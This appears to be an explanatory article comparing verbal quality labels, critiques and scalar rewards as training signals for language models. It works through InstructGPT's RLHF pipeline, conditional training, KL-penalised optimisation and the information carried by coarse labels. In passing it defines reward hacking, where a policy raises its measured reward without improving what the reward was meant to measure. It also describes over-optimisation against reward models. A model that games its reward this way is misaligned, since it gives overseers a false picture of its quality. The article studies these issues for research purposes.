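# Verbal Quality Labels and Numerical Rewards as Training Signals for Language Models

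## What forms can a judgment take when a model is trained on it?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, first learn language by predicting the next word across a very large collection of text. This stage, pretraining, does not produce an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a strong model that has had only pretraining. Given the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the calendar for 2009. Developers therefore train the model further, and much of this post-training uses judgments. A person, a program or another model evaluates an answer, and training makes answers that were judged good more likely.

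A judgment can be a number, a word such as "good" or "harmful", or a few sentences of criticism. The form matters because a model can learn only from the part of the judgment that the training signal includes. Direct comparisons between the forms are recent, and many use small models.

### The standard pipeline

Mathematically, a language model is a conditional probability distribution. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback in text generation, writes it as $P_\theta(y \mid x)$, the probability the model assigns to each possible response $y$ given a prompt $x$. The model builds up this probability token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), and $\theta$ stands for its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for its actions, such a distribution over actions is called a policy and written $\pi$, so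 "the policy" is the language model being trained.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the three-step method they used to build InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3. Most later researchers have either copied this method or disputed it.

Supervised fine-tuning came first. Contractors wrote model answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them, on about 13,000 prompts in all.

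Next came the reward model, a second language model that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the scalar reward. Labelers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and the reward model learned to reproduce the rankings by minimising

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\, E\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here $K$ is the number of responses ranked, $y_w$ is the response the labeler preferred in a given pair, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma$ turns the gap between their rewards into a probability. A gap of 0 means a labeler is equally likely to prefer either response, and a gap of 1 means about a 73% chance of preferring the one with the higher reward. Because the formula uses only gaps, a single reward of 2.3 has no meaning on its own, and adding ten to every reward leaves the loss unchanged. Ouyang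 and colleagues therefore had to set the zero point separately, by shifting the rewards so that the human-written answers averaged 0.

In the last step the policy wrote responses, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, adjusted the policy to maximise

$$E\left[\, r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{RL}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{SFT}(y \mid x)} \,\right]$$

The second part of the training objective is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It lowers the reward as the policy moves away from the reference policy, the model as it was before this stage of training. This is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgment, and a policy that moves too far may find responses that the reward model scores too highly. One variant of the objective adds a term that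 mixes in pretraining text. Labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is now one part of post-training. Lambert lists it alongside supervised fine-tuning and a newer technique, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether a mathematical answer is right or code passes its tests. Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of reward-based training, describes pipelines in which a language model replaces people as the judge that compares responses, while the rest of the method stays the same. Other judges are generative reward models, which write an assessment before giving a number or instead of giving one. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes them as more accurate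 and interpretable than scalar reward models.

### One answer in five forms

*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a running example in which a model is asked to write a Python function, flatten(lst), that returns a flat list of integers. Suppose a model writes a function that works but does everything twice. A judge could record an opinion of it in at least five ways.

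A critique is free-form written feedback. One of the specimens that Luo and colleagues give would fit: "The response is redundant but correct."

A quality label is one word or phrase from a fixed set called the label vocabulary. If the vocabulary is "excellent", "acceptable" and "poor", the function probably gets the label "acceptable". This label leaves out the reason for the judgment, though a more detailed vocabulary could keep some of it.

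A grade places the answer on a scale, say 5 out of 7. The scale has more steps than the three labels, but a 5 given for redundancy looks the same as a 5 given for any other reason.

A preference compares two answers. For example, a judge might prefer a redundant function to a compact one full of typos. A preference can distinguish between two answers that would both have been graded "acceptable", so it isn't simply a less informative grade, but it doesn't show whether either answer is good.

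The last form is a scalar reward, such as 0.8. Luo and colleagues point out that "redundant but correct" and "compact but has many typos" may both become 0.8, though they offer this as an illustration and did not measure how often it happens. Many algorithms learn from the advantage, which is how far a response's reward lies above or below the average for its prompt. If the average for the flatten request is 0.5, both functions have an advantage of 0.3. Training then makes both more likely, weighting them equally, and nothing in the signal favours removing the redundancy from one or the typos from the other.

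A single labeling session often produces several of these forms. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers grade each response from 1 to 7, answer yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice or ignored the instruction, and then rank the whole batch. The researchers trained the reward model on the rankings.

### Three differences that comparisons confuse

It helps to distinguish a judgment's resolution (how many verdicts are possible), its form (whether the verdicts are words), and its use (what the training algorithm does with them). The usual contrast between words and numbers covers only form. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) arranges training methods on a "compression spectrum" from full critiques to preferences and scalars. This works well enough for organizing the literature, but a step along the spectrum may change all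 three properties at once. The survey even counts InstructGPT's rankings as verbal judgments, although labelers gave them by sorting responses into numbered places.

Resolution is the number of different verdicts a signal allows. Numerical rewards can be as coarse as verbal labels, and the most common one in reasoning tasks has only two values. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as $r(y) \in \{0, 1\}$, with 1 for any response that a checking program accepts. The paper points out that this reward doesn't favor a policy that spreads its probability over every valid answer over one that always gives the same valid answer, or the reverse, because both earn the maximum expected reward of 1.

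Two experiments come close to changing resolution alone, and their results differ. *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025) trained a model with 3 billion parameters to locate items on a computer screen, using rewards with two, four, six or eight levels. The number of levels made almost no difference, with average scores over three benchmarks of 65.1, 65.2, 65.2 and 64.8. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to draw boxes around objects in photographs. One model got a continuous reward for how well its box overlapped the true one, while others got 1 if the overlap passed a threshold and 0 if not. Under a lenient standard, all of them scored about 0.78. Under standards stricter than their own training threshold, the models with binary rewards fell behind, because training had rewarded a passable box as much as a nearly perfect one. The continuous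 and binary versions also used different algorithms, so the comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of resolution. Coarse rewards seem to do harm when they erase differences that somebody later cares about.

A judgment can be given in words or numbers, and the choice matters less often than one would expect. *Bridging the Gap* gives as its simplest example of feedback a person saying whether an output is good or bad, and writes the possible replies as 0 and 1. For an algorithm that maximises a reward, "good" and 1 are the same signal. Words can make a difference only if the policy or the judge reads them, and often only the judge does. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) describes judges that produce critiques, suggestions and scores on several dimensions, all of which standard reinforcement learning reduces to one scalar. The words may still improve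 that scalar. In experiments with Qwen3-8B, *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) trained cheap reward models to stand in for an expert judge, one on the expert's written feedback and another on its scores alone. The policy received only a number in both cases, but the reward model trained on scores alone was much less robust, and over-optimisation set in within 200 steps in every round.

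Training can use a judgment in several ways. InstructGPT's pipeline trains the model to maximise it. In conditional training, the model learns to produce each response, good or bad, given the label or critique that response received, and the user later asks for the desired label. The "feedback-conditional policy" of Luo and colleagues does this with full critiques. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two other methods. In one, the model revises its answer after reading a critique and is then trained to give the revised answer without seeing the critique. In the other, the model is trained to predict the critique.

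The table places some familiar methods by what reaches the policy, which may be much less than the judge supplied.

| Method | The judge or checker supplies | Resolution | Form | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Rankings of responses | Fine | Number | Maximised |
| Verifiable rewards | Pass or fail | Two values | Number | Maximised |
| Generative judge with a final score | Critique and score | As fine as the scale | Number | Maximised |
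| Rejection sampling | Pass or fail | Two values | Neither: failures drop out of the data | Survivors imitated |
| Conditional training on labels | "Good", "bad" and so on | Size of the label vocabulary | Words | Conditioned on |
| Feedback-conditional policy | Critique | Fine | Words | Conditioned on |
| Self-distillation (Song and colleagues) | Critique and score | Fine | Words and number | Revised answers learned, weighted by reward |

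Some methods do not fit a single category. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, starts from written principles, but part of the method uses a model to compare responses, trains a scalar reward model on those comparisons, and then trains the policy to maximise the reward. Process reward models score every step of a solution, which gives the policy feedback at more points, though the score for each step can be as coarse as right or wrong.

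Luo and colleagues used the same judge, GPT-5-nano, to write the critiques for their own method and to assign the scores for the reward-maximising method they compared it with. A better judge therefore cannot explain any difference between the two. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of words, because the methods differ in resolution and use as well as form. A test of form alone would have to keep resolution and use the same, for instance by conditioning one model on "good" and another on "1".

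### Why the scalar became standard, and why researchers question it

Part of the reason is theoretical. In 2004 Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which says that whatever we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) works out exactly when this holds. It treats a goal as a set of preferences between outcomes, including gambles over outcomes, and proves that a reward can represent the goal if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. Four come from classical utility theory. The fifth governs how value builds up over time, and matters little when an episode is one prompt and one response, as it was for InstructGPT.

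Completeness is the axiom that fits verbal judgments least well, because it requires a ranking or a tie between any two outcomes. Bowling and colleagues note that a tie is different from having no preference at all, and that people may find virtues such as justice and mercy incomparable. A reviewer might likewise be unable to compare redundant code with code full of typos. Giving both a score of 0.8 records a tie that the reviewer never declared. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists the reward hypothesis among the assumptions that have shaped the field.

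Practical reasons probably counted for more. Reinforcement learning algorithms take numbers as input. According to *Putting Humans in the Natural Language Processing Loop* (2021), early systems used ratings directly (good-or-bad feedback for a dialogue agent, five-point ratings for machine translation) because numbers were easier to build into training, though less informative. But people are not very good at assigning rewards. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) observed that people tend to reward an agent relative to its current behavior, and proposed a separate model that learns the reward from easier kinds of feedback, such as comparisons. Such a model can also score far more attempts than any person could read. InstructGPT showed that this approach worked for a general-purpose assistant. In 2025, Wu found that scalars were still the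 most common format because they are simple and fit existing algorithms.

Unlike earlier learners, a language model can read verbal feedback. Song and colleagues object that standard training extracts "a single bit of information per rollout" (one sampled attempt), so a model that keeps failing gets no information about why. Luo and colleagues add that mixed or uncertain feedback has no obvious numerical value, and that scores from easy and hard tasks don't share a scale. Much of this doesn't contradict the reward hypothesis. For example, a pass-or-fail test may represent the goal of working code perfectly well and still give a model that never passes very little to learn from.

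*Discretizing Reward Models* (2026), by contrast, argues that scalar rewards can be too detailed. It finds that many popular reward models are oversensitive, meaning they give different scores to equally good responses, so training optimizes the policy for differences that aren't real. Its remedy is to make the rewards coarser.

Both complaints can be right, because they concern different properties of a signal. One property is information, or how much of the judge's verdict reaches the policy. Another is calibration, which is whether a grade, or the confidence a judge or model states, matches what it is supposed to stand for. For example, answers given 90% confidence should be right about nine times in ten. A third is exploitability, or how much room the signal leaves for reward hacking, in which the policy raises its measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure,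 or while harming it. The fourth is separation of behaviours, or whether the signal distinguishes different kinds of answer. If "acceptable" is the only label available, a judge gives it to both the redundant function and the one full of typos, and the policy has no reason to treat them as different kinds of answer unless labels such as "verbose" and "careless" are added.

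## How does a model learn from a label without maximising a reward?

Conditional training puts the judge's verdict in the text that the model reads, so no step needs a number. The result still has a lot in common with InstructGPT's pipeline, because the target of one round is the policy that would maximise a particular reward under a particular KL penalty. Further rounds act like a weaker penalty.

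### Sample, label, train, ask

Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, describe a simple version of the loop, which they call ALT. A model writes responses to a set of prompts, and a judge attaches a label to each response. In their work on toxic language the label vocabulary had five entries, from "very toxic" to "nontoxic". The researchers then put the label in front of the prompt and fine-tune the model to predict the response, which mainly means minimising

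$$-E\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, c)\right]$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response and $c$ the label. This is the usual loss of supervised fine-tuning, with a little extra text in the prompt. At use, the prompt begins with "nontoxic".

The model receives a label before it generates a response, although the judge chooses labels after reading the responses. Luo and colleagues point out that the feedback therefore depends on the response during training, but anyone can set it freely when using the model.

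Their feedback-conditional policy follows the same loop but uses critiques instead of labels. In the mathematics experiments, Qwen2.5-7B-base wrote eight answers to each problem. The researchers dropped problems where all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong. For each remaining problem, they kept one right and one wrong answer and had GPT-5-nano write a critique of each. They then put the critique, enclosed in special markers, before the problem and trained the model to predict the answer. When the trained model was used, the prompt began with a critique drawn at random from a pool of positive ones. The researchers used the judge's numerical scores to choose that pool, but not as rewards.

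The model learns to write the original answer, including its faults. Neither ALT nor the feedback-conditional policy uses revisions, although the survey by Tayal and colleagues describes the training data for such methods as a prompt, a critique and a revised answer. A critique therefore describes the whole response. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes this as a weakness, because a policy that treats feedback as a goal does not use it to work out which part of a failed attempt went wrong.

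Keeping the bad answers also gives the model more data to learn from. Rejection sampling discards them, so if a tenth of the answers pass, nine tenths of the data go unused. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, compared filtering with conditioning for agents that learn from recorded behaviour. A conditioned model can use every record, and may learn something from poor attempts that helps with good ones. But it must learn how behaviour varies with the outcome, which is harder than imitating the successes and may take a larger model.

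### What the model should learn

Bayes' rule gives the ideal result. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the reference policy writes response $y$, and $P(c \mid x, y)$ the probability that the judge then gives it label $c$. The probability of both happening is their product. Dividing by the overall frequency of the label gives the distribution of responses among those with that label:

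$$\pi(y \mid x, c) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, P(c \mid x, y)}{P(c \mid x)}, \qquad P(c \mid x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, P(c \mid x, y)$$

A model that fits the labelled data perfectly has exactly this distribution. Training is necessary because, as Luo and colleagues note, the judge's verdict exists only once the response is complete, so nobody can use the formula directly to choose the next word. (Their own selection of one right and one wrong answer per problem changes the mix of responses, so in their case the formula applies to the selected data and not to the reference policy's raw output.)

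Suppose the reference policy answers the flatten request in one of three ways. It writes a buggy function, A, with probability 0.6, a redundant one, B, with probability 0.3, and a compact and correct one, C, with probability 0.1. The judge is inconsistent and labels A "good" with probability 0.1, B with probability 0.5 and C with probability 0.9. In 1,000 samples there will be about 600 As, 300 Bs and 100 Cs, of which about 60, 150 and 90 will be labelled "good". These total 300, so the policy conditioned on "good" writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30.

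The policy has improved, but it still writes the redundant function most often and the buggy one a fifth of the time. The formula multiplies each response's probability by $P(c \mid x, y)/P(c \mid x)$. Since the numerator cannot exceed 1, one round can make a response at most $1/P(c \mid x)$ times as likely as before. Here the limit is 1/0.3, or about 3.3 times. C, which the judge approves nine times in ten, becomes 3 times as likely.

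Russo (2026) worked out in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* exactly how much a round achieves when the verdict is success or failure. For a single choice, the relative gain in the success rate equals the squared ratio of the standard deviation of the success chances to their mean. In the example this is 0.8, so the chance of a good label rises by 80%, from 0.30 to 0.54. The same quantity equals the chi-squared divergence between the old and new policies, which measures how far the policy has moved. Exact conditioning on the true measure of success therefore never makes a policy worse, but it can leave the policy almost unchanged. In Russo's example, two slot machines pay out with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. A player who starts by choosing at random and then conditions on winning raises the win rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, which is 1% of the possible gain.

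Conditioning limits increases in the probability of rare responses especially tightly. Russo shows that it gives the largest first-order improvement within a fixed chi-squared distance of the old policy. Under such a limit, a response's probability can rise from a small $\delta$ only to the order of $\sqrt{\delta}$. A limit on the KL divergence $D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ would allow a rise to the order of $1/\log(1/\delta)$, which is far larger when $\delta$ is tiny.

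### The same policy as the solution to a reward problem

InstructGPT's last step maximises a reward minus a KL penalty with weight $\beta$. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, gives a short derivation of the best possible policy. Probabilities have to sum to 1, so add a multiplier $\lambda$ for that constraint, differentiate with respect to $\pi(y \mid x)$, and set the result to zero. If $w$ is the new probability of a response divided by its probability under the reference policy, the condition becomes

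$$r(x,y) - \lambda = \beta\,(1 + \log w)$$

Solving for the policy gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Now let the reward be $\log P(c \mid x, y)$, the logarithm of the chance that the judge gives the desired label, and let $\beta$ be 1. The exponential cancels the logarithm, and what remains is the conditioned policy from Bayes' rule. Luo and colleagues prove this for critiques.

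*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) had already shown that, in general, KL-penalised training amounts to updating the reference policy on evidence from the reward. The idea comes from an older framework called control as inference. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a compact proof for any $\beta$ and notes that the same mathematics underlies variational inference, a standard way to approximate Bayesian updates. In Korbak and colleagues' example, the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive. Maximising it with a KL penalty of weight 1 gives the distribution of texts conditioned on being inoffensive, which is also the target of conditional training on the label "inoffensive".

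Conditioning can change the model less or more than maximising does, depending on the reward and the KL penalty. If the rewards are the judge's probabilities of outputting "good" (0.1, 0.5 and 0.9) and the KL weight is 0.1, the best policy produces C almost every time. With a KL weight of 1, maximising changes the model less than conditioning does.

| Training | A (buggy) | B (redundant) | C (compact) | Chance of "good" |
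|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Conditioned once on "good" | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Conditioned three times | 0.005 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Maximised, KL weight 1 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Maximised, KL weight 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.946 | 0.88 |
| Maximised, no KL penalty | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 |

The equivalence also works in reverse, which makes the strength of the penalty easier to picture. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the best policy, so we can subtract 0.9 from all three. With a KL weight of 0.1, the best policy is then the one we would get by conditioning on "good" labels from a much harsher judge, who calls C "good" every time, B about 2% of the time and A about 0.03% of the time. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly describes the reward as evidence and a strong penalty as making the update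 on it modest.

Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and argue that it would be a problem even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because people do not want a model that can write only one thing. They conclude that RLHF works more because of the KL penalty than because it maximises reward. This may overstate the penalty's role, since *Conditioning Predictive Models* reports that explicit KL penalties often make little difference in practice compared with stopping training at the same distance from the reference policy. Fan also notes that real training runs need not reach the theoretical optimum.

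If the reward is pass-or-fail and the checker accepts every correct answer and no incorrect one, conditioning on "pass" removes the incorrect answers and leaves the correct ones in their original proportions. Luo and colleagues show that the resulting policy earns the maximum reward. The reward alone does not score varied correct answers higher than a single repeated one, but conditioning keeps whatever variety the reference policy had among them.

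### Forward and reverse KL

Even when the two methods have the same target, they approach it differently, because KL divergence is not symmetric. Reverse KL averages over the policy's responses, so it is large when the policy generates responses that are unlikely under the target. Forward KL averages over the target's responses, so it is large when the policy gives too little probability to responses that are likely under the target.

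Suppose half of the target's solutions use a loop and half use recursion, and the policy always writes a loop. The reverse KL is log 2, about 0.69, and training might leave the policy there. The forward KL is infinite because the policy never writes a recursive solution. A model flexible enough to match the target exactly brings both measures to zero, so the difference matters when the model can't match it. The model then tends to concentrate on some of the target's solutions under reverse KL and to spread across all of them under forward KL.

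KL-penalised reinforcement learning minimises the reverse KL to the target, and conditional training minimises the forward KL. Luo and colleagues chose the forward KL because minimising it requires only examples of what the judge wrote. Minimising the reverse KL requires a value for $\log P(c \mid x, y)$, the log probability that the judge would produce that exact critique, which nobody can calculate for a human reviewer.

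The forward version also works with scalar rewards. Fan shows that one can sample from the reference policy, weight each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and train the model to imitate the weighted responses. In the flatten example with a KL weight of 0.1, each A has a weight of about 2.7, each B about 148 and each C about 8,100. This is supervised learning, but it aims at the reward-maximising policy, so a method can push a model strongly towards high-reward responses without a reinforcement learning algorithm. The drawback of such a strong push is that the outcome depends almost entirely on the Cs, which are a tenth of the samples.

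### Repeating the conditioning

ALT and the feedback-conditional policy both train for more than one round. After the first, the model writes new responses conditioned on the desired label, the judge labels them, and training continues on the newly labelled responses. Luo and colleagues call this online bootstrapping. If the model is conditioned on "good" but still writes the buggy function, the judge will probably label it "bad", and the model learns to associate that function with "bad" rather than "good".

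In the idealised case, each round starts from the previous round's conditioned policy and multiplies by the judge's probabilities again. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, give the closed form. For a single choice, after $k$ rounds,

$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, P(c \mid x, y)^k$$

After three rounds, A, B and C have probabilities of about 0.005, 0.34 and 0.66. Comparing this with the KL-penalised solution shows that $k$ rounds of conditioning have the same effect as maximising $\log P(c \mid x, y)$ with a KL weight of $1/k$. The limit of 3.3 applies only to the first round. After seven rounds, C has a probability of 0.95, slightly higher than after maximising with a KL weight of 0.1.

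Repeated indefinitely, this update has the same effect as maximising the reward without a penalty. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, proved that the update, which they call reward-weighted regression, never lowers the expected reward and eventually reaches the best policy. Their proof covers idealised policies that can take any form, not neural networks. Brun and Sun add that the process can only find the best response among those the starting policy sometimes gives, because a response with zero probability stays at zero. They also bound the speed, which depends on the ratio of the best response's score to the next best score. Progress is quick with C at 0.9 and B at 0.5, but Russo's player, with slot machines at 0.505 and 0.495, would need about 230 rounds to choose the better machine 99% of the time.

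Practical bootstrapping only approximates this. Luo and colleagues took four gradient steps per round in their main mathematics runs, so the model moved only part of the way to each round's target, and their positive critiques varied in wording. ALT adds each round's data to the earlier data, which dilutes the new samples. At the other extreme, Russo considers a policy that imitates its successes and collects fresh samples after every gradient step. Except for the size of the steps, this is REINFORCE, a classic algorithm for maximising reward.

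Luo and colleagues found that when the positive critiques they conditioned on included praise for concision, the model's answers became shorter during training and the loss became unstable. They suspect a feedback loop in which short answers earned praise for concision, and training on that praise made the next answers even shorter. Without the length-related critiques, answers grew steadily longer. Any trait that the judge tends to associate with the desired verdict could build up in the same way, whether or not it improves the answers.

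### Rare labels and lucky outcomes

Because the limit is $1/P(c \mid x)$, a rare label can change the policy a lot. If one answer in a thousand earns "excellent", conditioning on that label could make some answers a thousand times as likely. But 10,000 samples would contain only about ten "excellent" answers to learn from.

The theory of this problem comes from return-conditioned learning, in which an agent learns to predict its actions from the total reward, or return, that followed, and then acts as though a high return were on its way. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that the ideal policy has the same form as above, with the return in place of the label. They also bound how far the agent's average return can fall short of the return it conditions on. If the desired return occurs with probability at least $\alpha$, each of $H$ steps departs from its predictable result with probability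 at most $\epsilon$, and the agent lowers its target as rewards come in, the shortfall is at most

$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

even with unlimited data. When nothing is left to chance, $\epsilon$ is 0 and the shortfall disappears. With limited data, rarity does harm even then. In one of their examples, the agent learns to make the right first move only by conditioning on a return that occurs with probability at most $10^{-H/2}$, or one in ten billion for a task of 20 steps. More modest targets favour the wrong move. They saw a similar failure in a simulation with small networks, in which a point had to reach a goal surrounded by a ring of penalties. The recorded random walks rarely ended with a positive total, and the return-conditioned agents never learned to achieve one. With a reward that rose gradually towards the goal, they did well.

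Luo and colleagues expect language models to cope better with missing examples. The reference policy may almost never write a function that deserves unqualified praise, but the model will have seen "redundant but correct" and "compact but has many typos", and might combine the good half of each. They compare this to an image generator that can draw a banana surfing because it has seen bananas and surfers separately. Their theory does not guarantee that the model can do this, since the formula covers only feedback that occurs in the data. On a related task, Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that return-conditioned agents cannot in general join the good parts of two recorded attempts, even with unlimited data. Pretraining on language may well help models overcome this limit, but that has to be settled by experiment.

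Luck causes a separate problem. Suppose one slot machine always pays 0.9 and another pays 1 a tenth of the time and otherwise nothing. An agent that conditions on a return of 1 will always play the second machine, because the first never pays that much, and its average return will be 0.1. More rounds would not help, because the target is wrong. Another of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples has a good target but a poor starting policy. One machine wins 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the recorded player chose the better one only a tenth of the time. Conditioning on a win then gives an even split between the two. Repetition helps in this case, and after three rounds the agent would choose the better machine about 99% of the time.

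The choice of target can also make results somewhat better or worse. Russo simulated 100 slot machines, of which 99 averaged 0.5 with payouts mostly near 0 or 1, while one paid reliably around 0.9. Counting only fairly high payouts as successes identified the reliable machine faster than conditioning on the true average. An even higher threshold favoured the erratic machines, and the average payout fell. A label such as "flawless" could have the same effect if a judge awards it mainly to answers that divide opinion. ALT acknowledges that choosing what to condition on is a known difficulty, though when there are only a few labels, the obvious choice is the top one.

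Writing text involves less luck than most tasks, because each new word is added to the ones before it. Russo shows that a model that imitates successful responses word by word here reproduces their distribution exactly. An inconsistent judge slows the improvement but does not reverse it, as the flatten example shows. Luck matters more for agents that use search engines or talk to people. A model can learn to repeat a query that led to a success, but the next search may not return the page that made the first one useful.

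## How much information is lost in a label or a score?

A score such as 0.83 can carry more information than the label "good" because a numerical scale has more possible values. But some of the variation in scores comes from the judge's inconsistency, and a finer scale records that too. Information theory makes it possible to separate this variation from the variation that reflects differences in quality.

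Its unit is the bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The entropy of a label $L$ is the average uncertainty, in bits, about which label the judge will give:

$$H(L) = -\sum_{l} P(l)\,\log_2 P(l)$$

The entropy of a judge's labels is at most $\log_2 K$ bits per label when there are $K$ labels to choose from, and it reaches that limit only if the judge uses every label equally often. The limit is 1 bit for "good" and "bad", 2.32 bits for five labels and 6.66 bits for whole-number scores from 0 to 100. A judge who calls 90% of answers "good" and the rest "bad" supplies 0.47 bits per label.

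High entropy doesn't make a signal useful. A judge who picked scores by rolling a hundred-sided die would produce 6.64 bits per answer and no information about quality. For training, the relevant quantity is the mutual information between the true quality $Q$ and the label, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

$$I(Q;L) = H(L) - H(L \mid Q)$$

The last term is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the answer's quality is known. For the die, this equals the label's entire entropy, so the mutual information is zero.

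### A noisy judge

Suppose the quality of answers follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The judge's score is the true quality plus an independent error, also normal, with standard deviation $\sigma$. The score then carries

$$I(Q;S) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

bits about quality. If the errors vary as much as quality does, $\sigma$ is 1 and the score carries half a bit, however many decimal places the judge writes down.

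Now keep only the sign of the score, and call an answer "good" if it is above zero. Half the answers are "good", so the label has an entropy of 1 bit. An answer of quality $q$ gets that label with probability $\Phi(q)$, the share of the bell curve below $q$. Across all answers, this probability takes every value between 0 and 1 equally often, so the average remaining uncertainty is

$$\int_0^1 \big[-p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)\big]\,dp = \frac{1}{2\ln 2} \approx 0.72$$

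The label therefore carries $1 - 0.72 = 0.28$ bits about quality, which is 56% of what the score held. Five labels, with cut-offs that make them equally common, keep 86%. The balance shifts as the judge becomes more precise:

| Standard deviation of the judge's error | Raw score | Good/bad label | Five labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 bits | 0.28 bits (56%) | 0.43 bits (86%) |
| 0.5 | 1.16 bits | 0.54 bits (46%) | 0.94 bits (81%) |
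| 0.1 | 3.33 bits | 0.90 bits (27%) | 1.98 bits (59%) |

A coarse label loses more information when the judge is precise than when the judge is noisy. Even so, a precise judge's good/bad label carries more information (0.90 bits) than a very noisy judge's full score (0.50 bits), so improving the judge may help more than using a finer scale.

### How many categories people can use

Researchers in psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, have long faced the same trade-off in questionnaires. *Searching for the optimal number of response alternatives for the distress scale* describes a review in which Cox weighed signal against noise. More options let people express finer differences, but they add error if people cannot use them consistently. Cox concluded that two or three options transmit too little information and that using more than nine is not worthwhile.

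More recent evidence supports fine scales. Yang, Sung and Chou (2026), in *How continuous is continuous enough?*, gave 3,434 Taiwanese pupils a 60-item test of career interests, using ten response formats that ranged from five points to a continuous line. They measured reliability, the share of variation in the pupils' estimated interests that is not measurement error. For the least reliable of the six types of interest, reliability rose from 0.63 with five options to 0.73 with seven and 0.77 with nine, then stayed between 0.76 and 0.80 up to 20 options. Averaged over all six types, the gains slowed at about 7.6 options. But the 101-point and continuous scales were the most reliable, at about 0.84 for the same type of interest. Yang and colleagues suspect that some earlier studies underrated continuous scales because researchers grouped the responses into categories before analysing them.

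Ratings can be reliable without being informative, as when someone habitually marks the far end of every scale. *Using a Mixed IRT Model to Assess the Scale Usage* reports that such habits can account for up to 25% of the variation in scores and may artificially raise reliability. It cites work that found more of this variation on a six-point scale than on a four-point one, and reports that four to seven categories are usually recommended. In *Rasch analysis of the Meaning in Life Questionnaire*, respondents could not reliably tell the low and middle categories apart. The paper cites a suggestion to use seven points for experienced or highly verbal respondents and five for the general public.

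Most of this research concerns people rating themselves, and human labelers and language-model judges may not behave the same way when they rate answers. Still, InstructGPT's labelers used a seven-point scale, which is close to where the gains from adding options slow down. A finer scale also helps less when more judgments are combined. In simulations by Yang and colleagues with 200 respondents, moving from three options to a continuous scale raised reliability from 0.81 to 0.86 on an 11-item test, but only from 0.967 to 0.977 on a 61-item test. A reward model trained on many coarse judgments probably benefits from averaging in the same way.

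### Relabelling cannot add information

Suppose a program turns scores into labels, for instance by writing "good" whenever the score is above 0.7. Quality can then affect the label only through the score. The data-processing inequality states that in any such chain, $Q \to S \to L$,

$$I(Q;L) \le I(Q;S)$$

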